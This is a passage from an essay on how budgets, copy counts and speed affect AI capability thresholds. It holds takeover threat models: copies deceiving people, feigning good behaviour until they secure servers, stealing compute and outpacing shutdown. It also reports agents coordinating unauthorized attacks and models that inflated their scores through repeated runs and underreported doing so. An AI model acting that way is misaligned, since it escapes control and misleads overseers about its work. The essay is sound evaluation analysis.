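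What the agents tried is consistent with this. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 versions of the NanoGPT program, most of them small changes to a few settings, and the maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can improve training algorithms, submissions that changed how the model learns scored 0.226 on average, while those that changed only how the training run was set up scored 0.126. Spending didn't explain which models did well. GPT-5.6 Sol spent a median of $434 per task on exploration, considerably more than Claude Opus 5, but scored 0.059 lower.

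Cunningham and Shetty put the value of what an agent could find in March 2026 at about a week of professional labor in one passage and about a month in another, so their model is more useful as an explanation than as a source of numbers. They also assume that discoveries, the "apples" in the model, are independent, whereas in real research one discovery often leads to the next.

### What the expenditure horizon leaves out

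METR's method measures agents that work alone, but most researchers use AI as an assistant. A person working with an agent has a third curve, which may be higher than both the person's and the agent's. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people spent eight hours making a fine-tuning program run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight. Everyone in the study had AI help, so the results don't show how far a team's curve is above that of a person working alone. They do suggest that a better model can raise the team's curve a good deal, which a horizon for autonomous work wouldn't measure.

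The method also only works for problems where progress is fairly steady. If months of work produce nothing and then a breakthrough comes, nobody can say what a typical 1% improvement costs. A model's prior knowledge can also distort the results. When METR started some earlier runs from a 2024 record, Opus 4.7 applied improvements it had apparently learned about in training, so METR set those runs aside. METR doesn't know whether OpenAI or Anthropic has trained models on the speedrun itself.

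The results are also becoming dated. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its own experiments on automated research. It found that models differed greatly in how they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

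The expenditure horizon exists only if the agent's returns diminish faster than the human's. If the agent stays ahead of the human at every budget, their curves never cross and there is no horizon to report. METR notes that if agents stayed ahead in this way across all of frontier AI research, that research would count as automated under many definitions. Evaluators could then measure agents as they now measure people, by the cost of each further 1% improvement.

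For a threshold, this is less of a defect than it might seem, since the lack of a crossing point would itself be alarming. But no evaluator can test every budget. A test could show only that an agent stayed ahead up to, say, 10,000 dollars, and that claim also includes a budget.

### The price of a success

The expenditure horizon requires a score that can improve by small amounts, but many tasks can only be passed or failed. For these, *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the measure introduced earlier, the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If a model never succeeds, its cost-of-pass is infinite. They include human experts among the options and assume that a qualified expert nearly always succeeds, so the cheapest option always has a finite price.

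They tested models from 2024 and early 2025 and found that the best choice depended heavily on the task. All the models could add two-digit numbers, so the cheapest ones were the best choice. A correct sum cost about 400 times as much from OpenAI's o1 as from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, o1 was the better choice. A buyer who could use either Llama or a human expert would have paid about $15 per correct answer, compared with less than $3 for a buyer who could use either o1 or an expert.

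Erol and colleagues also tried majority voting, which means asking a model the same question three or four times and taking the most common answer. This can make a model more accurate, but it didn't reduce the cost of a correct answer on any of their six tests. A company that wants cheap answers would skip the extra attempts, but an attacker who needs one particular answer might pay for them.

Cost-of-pass is useful for a level because it combines reliability and price in one number, but it can mislead when calculated from an average. Model A in the invented table finishes 30% of jobs at 10 dollars each, which comes to about 33 dollars per finished job. If Model A can never do some of the jobs on the list, the cost-of-pass for those jobs is infinite, so the 33-dollar average doesn't apply to them. Using cost-of-pass also still requires a budget, because somebody has to decide how much to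 spend on each attempt before giving up.

### When more money doesn't buy a discovery

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which the hard part was having a good idea. The researchers took a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked two models that hadn't seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to each invent a new training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model could use 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars, but not the internet.

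Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it. That fell to 15% after Epoch AI corrected for the slower training Sol's method caused and excluded improvements that broke the rules. Even the remaining 15% seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't help at all.

Both models spent some of the budget making their results look better. They repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from random variation, and the transcripts show that both had recognized this would inflate their scores. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. An evaluator plotting the reported scores against spending would have seen a rising curve where there was little or no real progress, much as METR did with GPT-5 and Opus 4.1. Evaluators who use such a curve for a capability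 level therefore need to run fresh tests of the agent's results rather than relying only on the agent's own record.

Newer models had probably seen the paper in training, which should have made the task easier. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial version of the published one, but didn't fully solve the task. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks.

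The test supports only the claim that these models couldn't match one human discovery using 3,000 GPU-hours. It doesn't show what they would have done with 30,000. It also compares them with a finished paper, not with a human team on the same budget, so it doesn't identify the budget at which one overtakes the other. Still, ten times as many repeats of the same training run seem very unlikely to have led Fable 5 to a better method.

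### Why not use the largest budget available?

Evaluators could avoid choosing a budget by spending as much as they can. This has a strong appeal for safety, because a criminal group or a government won't stop at the evaluators' limit, and a test that ends too early can make a dangerous model look safe. If a capability level is meant to show whether a model could cause harm, it seems natural to look for the most the model can do.

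This works well when the curve has clearly flattened. Once Model A has reached its plateau, it finishes half the jobs whether the evaluator spends 1,000 dollars on each or 10,000, so the exact figure hardly matters. Cunningham argues that agents have mostly been either cheaper than people or unable to do a task at all, which is most plausible for tasks of this kind. The argument fits the speedrun less well, because Opus 4.8 kept up with people until about 3,300 dollars but was far behind at 10,000. METR also found that the newer models it tested kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, with each doubling adding a roughly similar amount. Their results would probably have improved a little more with a larger budget.

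The largest budget available also differs between evaluators. A nonprofit may be able to afford 10,000 dollars for one run, but 100 tasks with six runs each would cost 6 million dollars per model. A developer that owns its chips could afford much larger runs. Budgets change over time too. Ruiloba Portilla found that the number of tokens at which scores peak has generally grown, so a budget that reached the plateau for last year's models may be too small for this year's. If the evaluator raises the budget each time without recording it, nobody can tell how much of an apparent improvement came from the new model and how much from the larger budget.

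In most of the periods that Ruiloba Portilla examined, the run that used the most tokens didn't get the highest score, so an evaluator looking for the best score a model can get has to try several budgets anyway.

A test with a large token budget can also hide big differences in how many tokens models need. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models trained with a certain amount of computation needed about 111,000 tokens to score 70%, while models trained with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. A test with a budget of 2 million tokens would show that both groups can reach 70%, but not that one group needs far fewer tokens to do it.

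A large budget is a good choice when the purpose is to rule out a danger, but the evaluator should still state it and report results at smaller budgets too. This adds little expense when an agent's work can be scored as it goes, since a $10,000 run can be scored when it has spent $100 and again at $1,000. These intermediate scores are only a rough guide to what a smaller budget would achieve, because an agent that has to finish for $100 may work quite differently from one that has spent the first $100 of $10,000.

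## The argument that danger depends on labor at scale

A stated budget covers only one attempt by one copy. The argument for also counting speed and the number of copies has four steps:

1. Some catastrophes require a large amount of skilled work, not a single feat.
2. The amount of work that AI can supply is the number of copies times their speed, the quality of their work and the hours they run.
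3. Cost and available chips limit how many copies an actor can run.
4. A level that describes one copy therefore doesn't settle whether such a catastrophe is possible.

The argument applies only to some catastrophes. Overpowering an army or running a research program takes many people a long time, but an attacker who wants one set of instructions for a weapon needs only one success.

For example, an actor who runs 1,000 copies around the clock at five times human speed, with 60% of their work usable, gets 1,000 × 5 × 0.6 × 24 = 72,000 hours of useful work a day. That is as much as 9,000 people working eight hours each. Ord uses a similar unit, the human-days of AI work done each day.

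This multiplication assumes that quantity can make up for quality, which is doubtful. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that if it always could, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Multiplying by the number of copies makes sense only for work that a single copy can already do, and even then each extra copy adds less.

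Someone who steals a model still has to pay to run it, which limits how many copies they can run. Ord points out that if a model needs a lot of inference, stealing its weights saves little for anyone who wants to use it at scale.

Critics could reply that a capability level based on one copy already implies that many can run, since the chips that trained a model can run many copies of it. This is roughly true for a large developer, but "many" could mean a million or hundreds of millions, and a criminal group that rents chips may be able to afford only a few copies.

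### A population large enough to overpower humanity

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky describes a threat that depends almost entirely on the number of AI systems. He assumes each system can do about what a skilled person can do remotely from a computer. Other writers had imagined a single superintelligent system that could out-plan humanity and invent new weapons. Karnofsky leaves aside why the systems would want to attack.

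Karnofsky estimates that several hundred million copies could run, which is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google and around 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, so their number might grow to billions. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization over the internet. Most people would find that alarming even if none of the attackers was a genius.

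The strength of the argument depends on the number of copies. About 5 billion people are of working age, so 300 million copies would equal 6% of them. Steinhardt's forecast for 2030, also for AI with roughly human abilities, implies about 1.5 million copies at human speed, or 0.03%. A label such as "human-level" fits both populations, although only the larger is anywhere near the size of humanity.

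Humans would outnumber even 300 million copies by about 17 to 1. The copies' longer hours would partly make up for this. A copy can run for 8,760 hours a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so 300 million copies at human speed could do the work of 1.3 billion employees. That still isn't a majority, so Karnofsky's case depends on the number of copies growing, which requires them to earn more than they cost to run.

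Many companies and governments will also have AI systems, which might keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this would fail if the systems coordinated against humans, because the defenders' systems would join the attackers. This is a strong assumption. If half the copies stayed loyal, the defenders would have as much AI labor as the attackers, plus all the people.

Some evidence suggests that copies can coordinate without being told to. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) describes an incident in which agents inside OpenAI's systems set up a message board, shared the security flaws they had found, and coordinated unauthorized attacks on other organizations' systems. Because these agents all worked within one company's infrastructure, the incident is weak evidence that models from rival developers would coordinate.

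Even a hundred million copies can't do much in the physical world without bank accounts, passwords or machinery. Karnofsky expects them to get help by paying, deceiving or threatening people, who could then rent property and servers in their own names. People may also give AI systems much of this access because letting AI manage businesses, robots and weapons is profitable.

The most obvious defense is to switch off the chips. Karnofsky thinks AI systems could avoid this by behaving well until they had secured a "headquarters", meaning servers that humans couldn't easily shut down. Human allies might own the servers, or the AI systems might use a company's own data center while appearing to do their assigned work. He suggests that a fairly modest property could house a huge population of AI systems.

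That last claim looks doubtful for language models. Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6 imply that, with short contexts, running 300 million copies at human thinking speed (about 8 tokens per second) would take about 12% of all the GB200 and GB300 chips that existed at the end of 2025. With long contexts, it would take nearly five times as many of these chips as existed. That many copies would be very hard to hide. A few thousand would be much easier, but they would then need some way to grow in number.

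Strict limits on the number of copies might not remove the danger either. If people ran human-level AI on only a tiny share of the world's chips, one escaped copy could hack or rent some of the rest, and it would have few other AI systems to compete with. Karnofsky quotes Carl Shulman, who describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." The size a population could reach therefore depends more on the chips that copies could later access than on the number of copies a developer runs on release day.

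### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research already depends on large amounts of skilled labor. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. If so, a large increase in their number or speed should make progress faster, though probably not proportionally.

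Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the supply of labor as a formula. They imagine an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher:

total research labor = H + (A × K) / c

H is the number of human researchers, K is the computing power available for inference, A is the quality of the algorithms, and c is the computing power that one copy needs. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for 10,000 copies. Running the copies raises its research labor from the equivalent of 1,000 researchers to 11,000. If each copy needs 100 times as much computing power, the company can run only 100 copies, and its labor rises by 10%. One copy can replace a researcher in both cases, so a capability level based on a single copy would be the same.

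Better algorithms raise A, so more copies can run on the same chips, and the extra copies can improve the algorithms further. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research group Forethought, argues that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would then become much faster and might keep accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion.

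The number of AI copies can matter even when AI can do only part of a job. Tadepalli models AI research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. The tasks depend on one another, so too little work on one holds back the research as a whole. The table applies Tadepalli's formula, using the paper's central estimate of how easily one task can substitute for another. An output of 1 is what the human staff would achieve alone.

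| AI labor available | Output if AI can do half the tasks | Output if AI can do 90% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the human staff | 2 | 2 |
| 9 times the human staff | 4.2 | 10 |
| 99 times the human staff | 5.5 | 68 |

The more capable system produces 12 times as much as the less capable one when AI labor is plentiful, but it is no more useful when labor is scarce, because there isn't enough to cover the extra tasks. The output of the system that can do 90% of the tasks ranges from 2 to 68, depending only on how much labor the chips can supply.

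In this model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli estimated both rates from recent data and ran 200,000 simulations that allowed for uncertainty. The acceleration occurred in 49% of them, but Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as a probability. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. The acceleration never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

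If that is right, a threshold for automated AI research that ignored running costs would leave out the most informative number. But the evidence is thin, because published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli's definition of efficiency also includes better work on the same task, so the result reflects quality as well as price.

The biggest objection is that researchers need chips for experiments as well as for running copies. If a laboratory can test only ten ideas a week, a million copies proposing ideas may hardly help. Whitfill and Wu looked for evidence in how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. One version of their analysis suggested that labor can readily replace computing power. The other, which assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, suggested that labor can hardly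 replace it. They had only 27 observations and rough data, so the question is still open.

Even if experiments are the bottleneck, a capability level that describes only one copy won't be enough, because the danger would then depend on how much computing power a company has for experiments, which such a level also leaves out.

The amount of AI labor can also grow quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that total AI cognitive labor is growing more than 500 times faster than total human cognitive labor. Automated research that adds little this year could contribute more than human research a few years later, even if individual copies get no better at it.

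For this reason, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, want companies to track more than benchmark scores. Their proposed measures include how companies divide their computing power among research activities and how much of their research spending goes to computing instead of people. These figures would show if a company began to use far more of its chips to run AI researchers, which a test of one copy would miss.

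### Copies that pay their own way

An AI system that escaped its developer's control, or that somebody deliberately released, would need computing power to keep running. If it had to buy this, it would survive only as long as its earnings covered its costs. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the condition as:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud services + transaction fees + failed attempts

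One AI agent reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. A different model reportedly costs about $1 an hour to run in some setups. If an agent with those earnings ran for all 168 hours of the week at that rate, it would cost $168 and have $32 left, assuming no other expenses. It would break even at about $1.19 an hour.

Suppose each copy earns 200 dollars a week and costs 1 dollar an hour to run, or 168 dollars a week. If the copies pool their surplus and start a new copy whenever they have enough to run it for a week, the population would grow by 19% a week, and one copy would become about 8,700 in a year. If the price were 25% higher, at 1.25 dollars an hour, equally capable copies would each lose 10 dollars a week, and the population would die out once its savings were gone.

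This growth couldn't last long in practice. Those 8,700 copies would publish more than 17 million blog posts a week, and the income from each post would surely collapse. The copies would have to find other work, and because they have the same skills, they would compete for the same jobs.

Ability still matters, because it affects revenue. Qu and colleagues cite a test in which leading agents completed 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects. Suppose a project pays $500 and each attempt takes ten hours. At a 2.5% success rate, an attempt earns $12.50 on average, so the agent breaks even if it costs $1.25 an hour to run. At 25%, it would break even at $12.50 an hour. The 2.5% result is from 2025, and newer agents would probably do better, so they could cover higher running costs.

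Qu and colleagues add that, to survive, the system must also start new copies faster than others shut them down. If cloud companies found and shut down 20% of the copies each week, the population in the example would shrink despite making a profit.

Copies might also steal computing power. Crawley and Tanaka list several ways, such as using stolen access keys or breaking into servers and installing a model whose weights anyone can download. The victims would pay for the computing, so its cost would no longer limit the number of copies. The population could grow as long as the copies took over new machines faster than they lost old ones.

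Crawley and Tanaka show mathematically that whether a population of AI copies grows or shrinks can depend on its size alone. In their model, the population loses a fixed share of its copies in each period and adds new copies whenever it gains access to more computers. Size makes no difference if the copies work separately, because additions and losses rise together, but if they collaborate, a larger group is more likely to gain that access.

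Suppose a population of copies loses 20% of its starting number each period, and a successful joint attempt adds as many copies as it started with. It needs a success rate above 20% to grow on average. Ten copies that succeed 10% of the time will lose two copies and gain one in an average period, while a thousand that succeed 30% of the time will lose 200 and gain 300. The small group dies out and the large one grows, even though each copy has the same ability in both. Ecologists call this the strong Allee effect.

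If AI populations behave like this, a safety test of ten copies could miss a danger that appears with a thousand. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend increasing the number of agents gradually in a controlled environment and measuring how their hacking ability changes. But their deliberately simple model assumes that defenders catch the same share of copies however many there are, and that there are always more computers to take over. A thousand copies breaking into servers would probably attract more attention than ten, so defenders could catch a large enough share to stop the growth.

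### Crimes that pay only when they are cheap

Cost per attempt matters most clearly in mass cybercrime. Criminals make money from an attack if the chance of success times the amount stolen is greater than the cost of trying.

Suppose a criminal sends people fraudulent messages based on research into their lives. One message in 1,000 succeeds, and the average victim loses 2,000 dollars, so each message brings in 2 dollars on average. If researching and writing each message takes 10 dollars' worth of a person's time, the scheme loses money. If an AI system does equally good work for 10 cents a message, a million messages cost 100,000 dollars and bring in 2 million dollars from 1,000 victims.

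Low costs also change who is worth attacking. At the same success rate, the criminal needs victims who will lose more than 10,000 dollars each if a message costs 10 dollars, but only more than 100 dollars each if it costs 10 cents. A level such as "can write a convincing personalized scam" would describe both systems, even though only the cheaper one makes it profitable to attack ordinary people.

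Attacks on software can follow the same economics. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) reports that GPT-4, a model from 2023, could exploit some publicly known software flaws for a few dollars each, less than hiring a person would cost. Attackers can also run many such attempts at once. This reasoning still holds even though the prices are out of date.

Making a crime cheaper to attempt doesn't always make it much more common. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) noted that automation could let criminals target many people in parallel, but found no sign of a drastic increase in phishing at the time. Spam filters may stop most messages, and criminals still need ways to collect and launder the money, so writing the messages may not have been their main expense.

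Criminals also compete with one another. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) considers a hypothetical "crime-gang-in-a-box" that does much of the work of cybercrime. It predicts immediate competition for resources in areas such as ransomware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Ten times as many AI attackers would therefore probably cause less than ten times as much damage. Defenders can also use cheap copies, for example to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

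### When defenders work at human speed

Speed matters for more than the total amount of labor, because a fast copy can finish a long chain of steps before anyone reacts.

Suppose breaking into a company's network takes 40 steps, each of which takes a person an hour and depends on the one before. The company's security team needs 12 hours to notice the attack and cut off access. An AI working at human speed would have completed 12 steps by then. Adding a thousand copies wouldn't help much with this network, though they could attack a thousand other companies. A single copy working at 50 times human speed would finish all 40 steps in 48 minutes.

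That speed is within the range Amodei expects, but delays outside the copy's control could reduce its lead. If a fifth of the 40 hours were spent waiting for other systems, the fast copy would still wait eight hours and would finish in about 8.6, ahead of the security team. If half were spent waiting, the attack would take more than 20 hours and the team would be in time.

Defenders can automate their responses too, but people will probably still make some decisions. Chan and colleagues point out that institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and that faster AI research may not speed this up. Automated researchers could also produce more code and experiments than human staff have time to check.

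Serial speed also makes switching off the chips a less reliable defense. If a company took one day to decide on a shutdown, a copy running at 50 times human speed could do 1,200 hours of work in that time, or about 30 working weeks. Fifty copies at human speed could match that total, but each would have only 24 hours to react to what the company was doing and change its plans.

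## When more or faster copies make up for less ability

A capability level that combined the number of copies, their speed and the quality of their work into one figure would need an exchange rate between them. Multiplying the three together, for example, assumes that twice as many copies could make up for each being half as good. An evaluator can calculate an exchange rate for some kinds of work, but in others no number of copies makes up for a missing ability.

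### Many attempts at one task

Suppose a copy has a 2% chance of completing a task, each attempt is independent of the others, and a reliable checker recognizes a success. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13%, so at least one succeeds 87% of the time. For a success rate p and k attempts, the formula is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

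By this formula, 35 attempts with a 2% chance of success each are about as good as one attempt with a 50% chance, and 228 are as good as one with a 99% chance. If 35 attempts by the weaker model cost less than one by the stronger, the weaker model is the better buy.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested repeated sampling on models that are now old. They had DeepSeek-Coder-V2 repair real software faults and checked each repair with automatic tests. It fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts, while the best system of the time fixed 43% with one. With five attempts per fault, it fixed more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with one (29.6% compared with 26.7%) and cost about a fifth as much.

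But this gain is much smaller than the formula predicts. If DeepSeek had had a 15.9% chance of fixing every fault, 20 attempts would have fixed 97% of them. Its chances must have varied greatly between faults, from fairly high to almost zero. The gap was even wider for Gemma-2B, a small Google model that solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems on the first attempt. The formula predicts that it would solve 86% within 10,000 attempts, but it solved 7.1%. Eight models from another family, Pythia, solved none of these problems in 10,000 attempts.

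Running more copies of a model with an average success rate of 2% can therefore help a lot or not at all. If the model has a 2% chance on every task, 100 independent attempts at each task raise its success rate to 87%. If it always completes the same 2% of tasks and never completes the rest, its success rate stays at 2% however many copies run.

Brown and colleagues found that, within a family of models, a smaller model needed a roughly fixed multiple of a larger one's attempts to match its success rate. When they plotted success against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale, the curves for larger and smaller models had similar shapes and were a roughly constant distance apart. METR's *Metrics of model ability* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this holds between generations, since new models seem to reach some scores that were almost impossible for earlier ones, however much was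 spent on running them. Capability thresholds are mostly about abilities of that kind, for which an earlier model would need a nearly infinite number of attempts to match a new one.

### When nobody can tell which attempt worked

Extra attempts help only if there is a way to pick out the successful one. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, answer mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. At least one answer was right for 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts, and for 98.4% with 10,000. But when the researchers chose an answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

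A checker that makes mistakes also limits what extra attempts can achieve. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for the share of accepted answers that are wrong, where α is the chance that an answer is right and ε is the chance that the checker accepts a wrong one:

share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

Suppose the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If a model is right 2% of the time, a third of the accepted answers are wrong. An actor who uses the first accepted answer will succeed 64% of the time with up to 100 attempts, and at most 67% of the time with any number. If a model is right half the time, only 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. Because the same checker is much less reliable for the weaker model, counting only the extra attempts that model needs understates the value of ability.

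Evaluators can miss wrong answers that a checker accepts if they use the same checker to choose answers and to grade them. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) used ordinary programming tests to choose among a model's attempts and stricter tests to grade the chosen programs, which revealed errors the ordinary tests had missed. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier findings that the best number of attempts is often small when the checker is imperfect.

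People can do the checking, but their time costs money. A model with a 2% success rate needs 50 attempts on average to succeed once, and if a person takes ten minutes to check each attempt, that adds up to more than eight hours of checking. That is acceptable for a job that would take the person a week, but not for one that would take an hour. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) similarly warns finance chiefs that a cheaper model may need more attempts, time or human review.

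Of the threats already described, software attacks are best suited to repeated attempts, because an attacker usually learns at once whether an exploit works. But failed attempts can alert the defenders, so even with software an attacker may not get 100 tries without being detected.

### Jobs with steps in sequence

Many jobs consist of different steps, not repeated attempts at the same one, and some of the steps have to wait for others. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the most that extra workers can speed up such a job. If a share p of the work divides perfectly among s copies and the rest must happen in sequence, then:

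speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 10% of a job must be done in sequence, that part takes a tenth of the original time however many copies run, so adding copies can't make the job more than ten times faster. The table gives the speedup for different numbers of copies.

| Share of the job in sequence | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
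| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

A copy that works 100 times as fast speeds up every step, including those that must be done in order, so it finishes the whole job in a hundredth of the time. The gain is smaller if the copy has to wait for other systems, just as the gain from adding copies is smaller if some steps must be done in order.

The law applies to a job of fixed size. An actor with more copies can also take on a larger job, which may keep the extra copies fully occupied.

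*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested the law on teams of one to five agents. Each team had 20 small programming tasks. In one version 18 were independent, in another ten formed a chain, and in a third 16 depended on one another. When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the median team worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. Teams gained the most speed on independent tasks, as the law predicts, but even there they usually fell short of the maximum speedup it allows.

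When the agents divided the work themselves, the median speedup was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent. Agents overwrote one another's files and started tasks before the work those tasks depended on was ready. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. On the most sequential jobs with preassigned tasks, teams used 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent on average, for a speedup of 1.13.

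### Teams of agents in practice

A team of agents might also do better work than one agent, even if it isn't much faster. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four. They tested nine models from 2025 on six sets of tasks and tried four ways of organizing a team, 260 combinations in all. Each team as a whole had about the same computing budget as the single agent.

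The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, where one agent could study regulation while others studied company filings and operations, the best kind of team scored 63%, compared with 35% for a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. In one case, one agent looked up a recipe, another checked the available materials and a third made the item, although only the third agent's work was necessary. Across all the tasks, teams did 0.3% worse on average.

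Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks, which suggests that copies help most when the model is weak. But a weak model wasn't enough by itself. Teams gained almost nothing on a set of command-line tasks, even though single agents scored about the same on those as on financial analysis.

Because the budgets were equal, the study shows what happens when an operator divides a fixed amount of computation among several agents. A company or attacker with more money could give each of the four agents a full budget and might get better results. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may coordinate better.

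Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested teams of up to 32 agents building web applications. The average tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents and then rose, so they treat eight as the most efficient size. Tokens per agent seems the wrong measure for a buyer, who pays for all the agents. Total tokens kept rising as teams grew, and this part of the study didn't measure whether larger teams built better applications.

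In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a much larger software project from early 2026. Sixteen copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns code written by people into instructions for a machine. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux operating system. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and it cost just under $20,000. Carlini thought this was a fraction of what it would have cost without AI.

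The copies worked well in parallel while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each could choose a different one. Compiling Linux was a single large task, so all 16 copies found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini got them working in parallel again by using an existing compiler for most of the Linux files, so that each copy could look for faults in a different part. The number of useful copies therefore depended on how a person arranged the work. Carlini also put most of the effort into the copies' tests and environment, because flawed tests would lead them to solve the wrong problem.

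The model's ability still limited the result. An earlier model, Opus 4.5, had produced a working compiler, but it couldn't compile any large real project. Opus 4.6's compiler could, but near the end, new features and fixes often broke parts that already worked. Carlini tried hard to fix several remaining faults but didn't fully succeed, and more copies of the same model would probably have had the same trouble.

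### Why research rewards speed more than numbers

Researchers who work at the same time sometimes duplicate one another's work, and they can't build on results that others haven't finished. Doubling their number therefore usually less than doubles progress. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect and often describe it with an exponent, λ:

rate of progress = speed × (number of researchers)^λ

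If λ is 1, progress grows in proportion to the number of researchers. If λ is 0.5, it grows as the square root of that number, so 100 times as many researchers make progress only 10 times faster. Making the same researchers 100 times faster avoids this penalty because they can still use each result before starting on the next. They do a century's work in a year, provided their experiments speed up as well.

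This changes which arrangement of copies is best. In Dean's example, the same chips could run 440,000 copies, or 1,000 copies that were each 30 times faster. The fast copies would produce only a fifteenth as many tokens in total. But with λ at 0.5, having 440 times as many copies multiplies research progress by only about 21, the square root of 440, so the fast copies would make about 1.4 times as much progress. The two arrangements are equal when λ is about 0.56, and above that the slower, more numerous copies do better.

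The square root is an assumption, and the true value for AI researchers could be quite different. Copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas, which would increase the penalty. Carlini's 16 copies, for example, all fixed the same bug. But copies could also share notes faster than people do, which would reduce the penalty.

The need to run experiments limits how much extra copies or more speed can help. When a company has chips for only a fixed number of experiments, extra or faster researchers will spend more of their time waiting. If the copies run on the same supply of chips, adding copies also reduces the number of experiments. Better judgment would still help, since a researcher who chose experiments that worked twice as often would get twice as many results from the same chips.

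Chips appear to have already been scarce at OpenAI in August 2026, when the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. The computing power used for one kind of training on those models fell by 59% in the following week, but work on other models took up about 85% of what this freed. Researchers seem to have had other experiments ready to run as soon as chips became available.

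### What OpenAI gets from its agents

OpenAI's staff use agents heavily enough that some of these limits should appear. Until June 2026, agents in the research organization ran for fewer total hours than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for about three times as many hours as people worked. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June the heaviest 1% of daily users across the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, which requires running several agents at once.

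The spending is large even compared with skilled labor. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, an eight-hour day of human work costs $1,200. The median researcher's $600 a day would buy half a day of that work, and the $7,000 used by a researcher at the 90th percentile would buy nearly six days. By November some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day, or about 19 human days, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The August figures use OpenAI's customer prices, so the company's own costs are probably lower.

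Spending by itself doesn't show how much work OpenAI gets in return. Cunningham shows how the two would be related if a company spent exactly the right amount, meaning that the last dollar brought in one dollar of value:

total value = spending / elasticity

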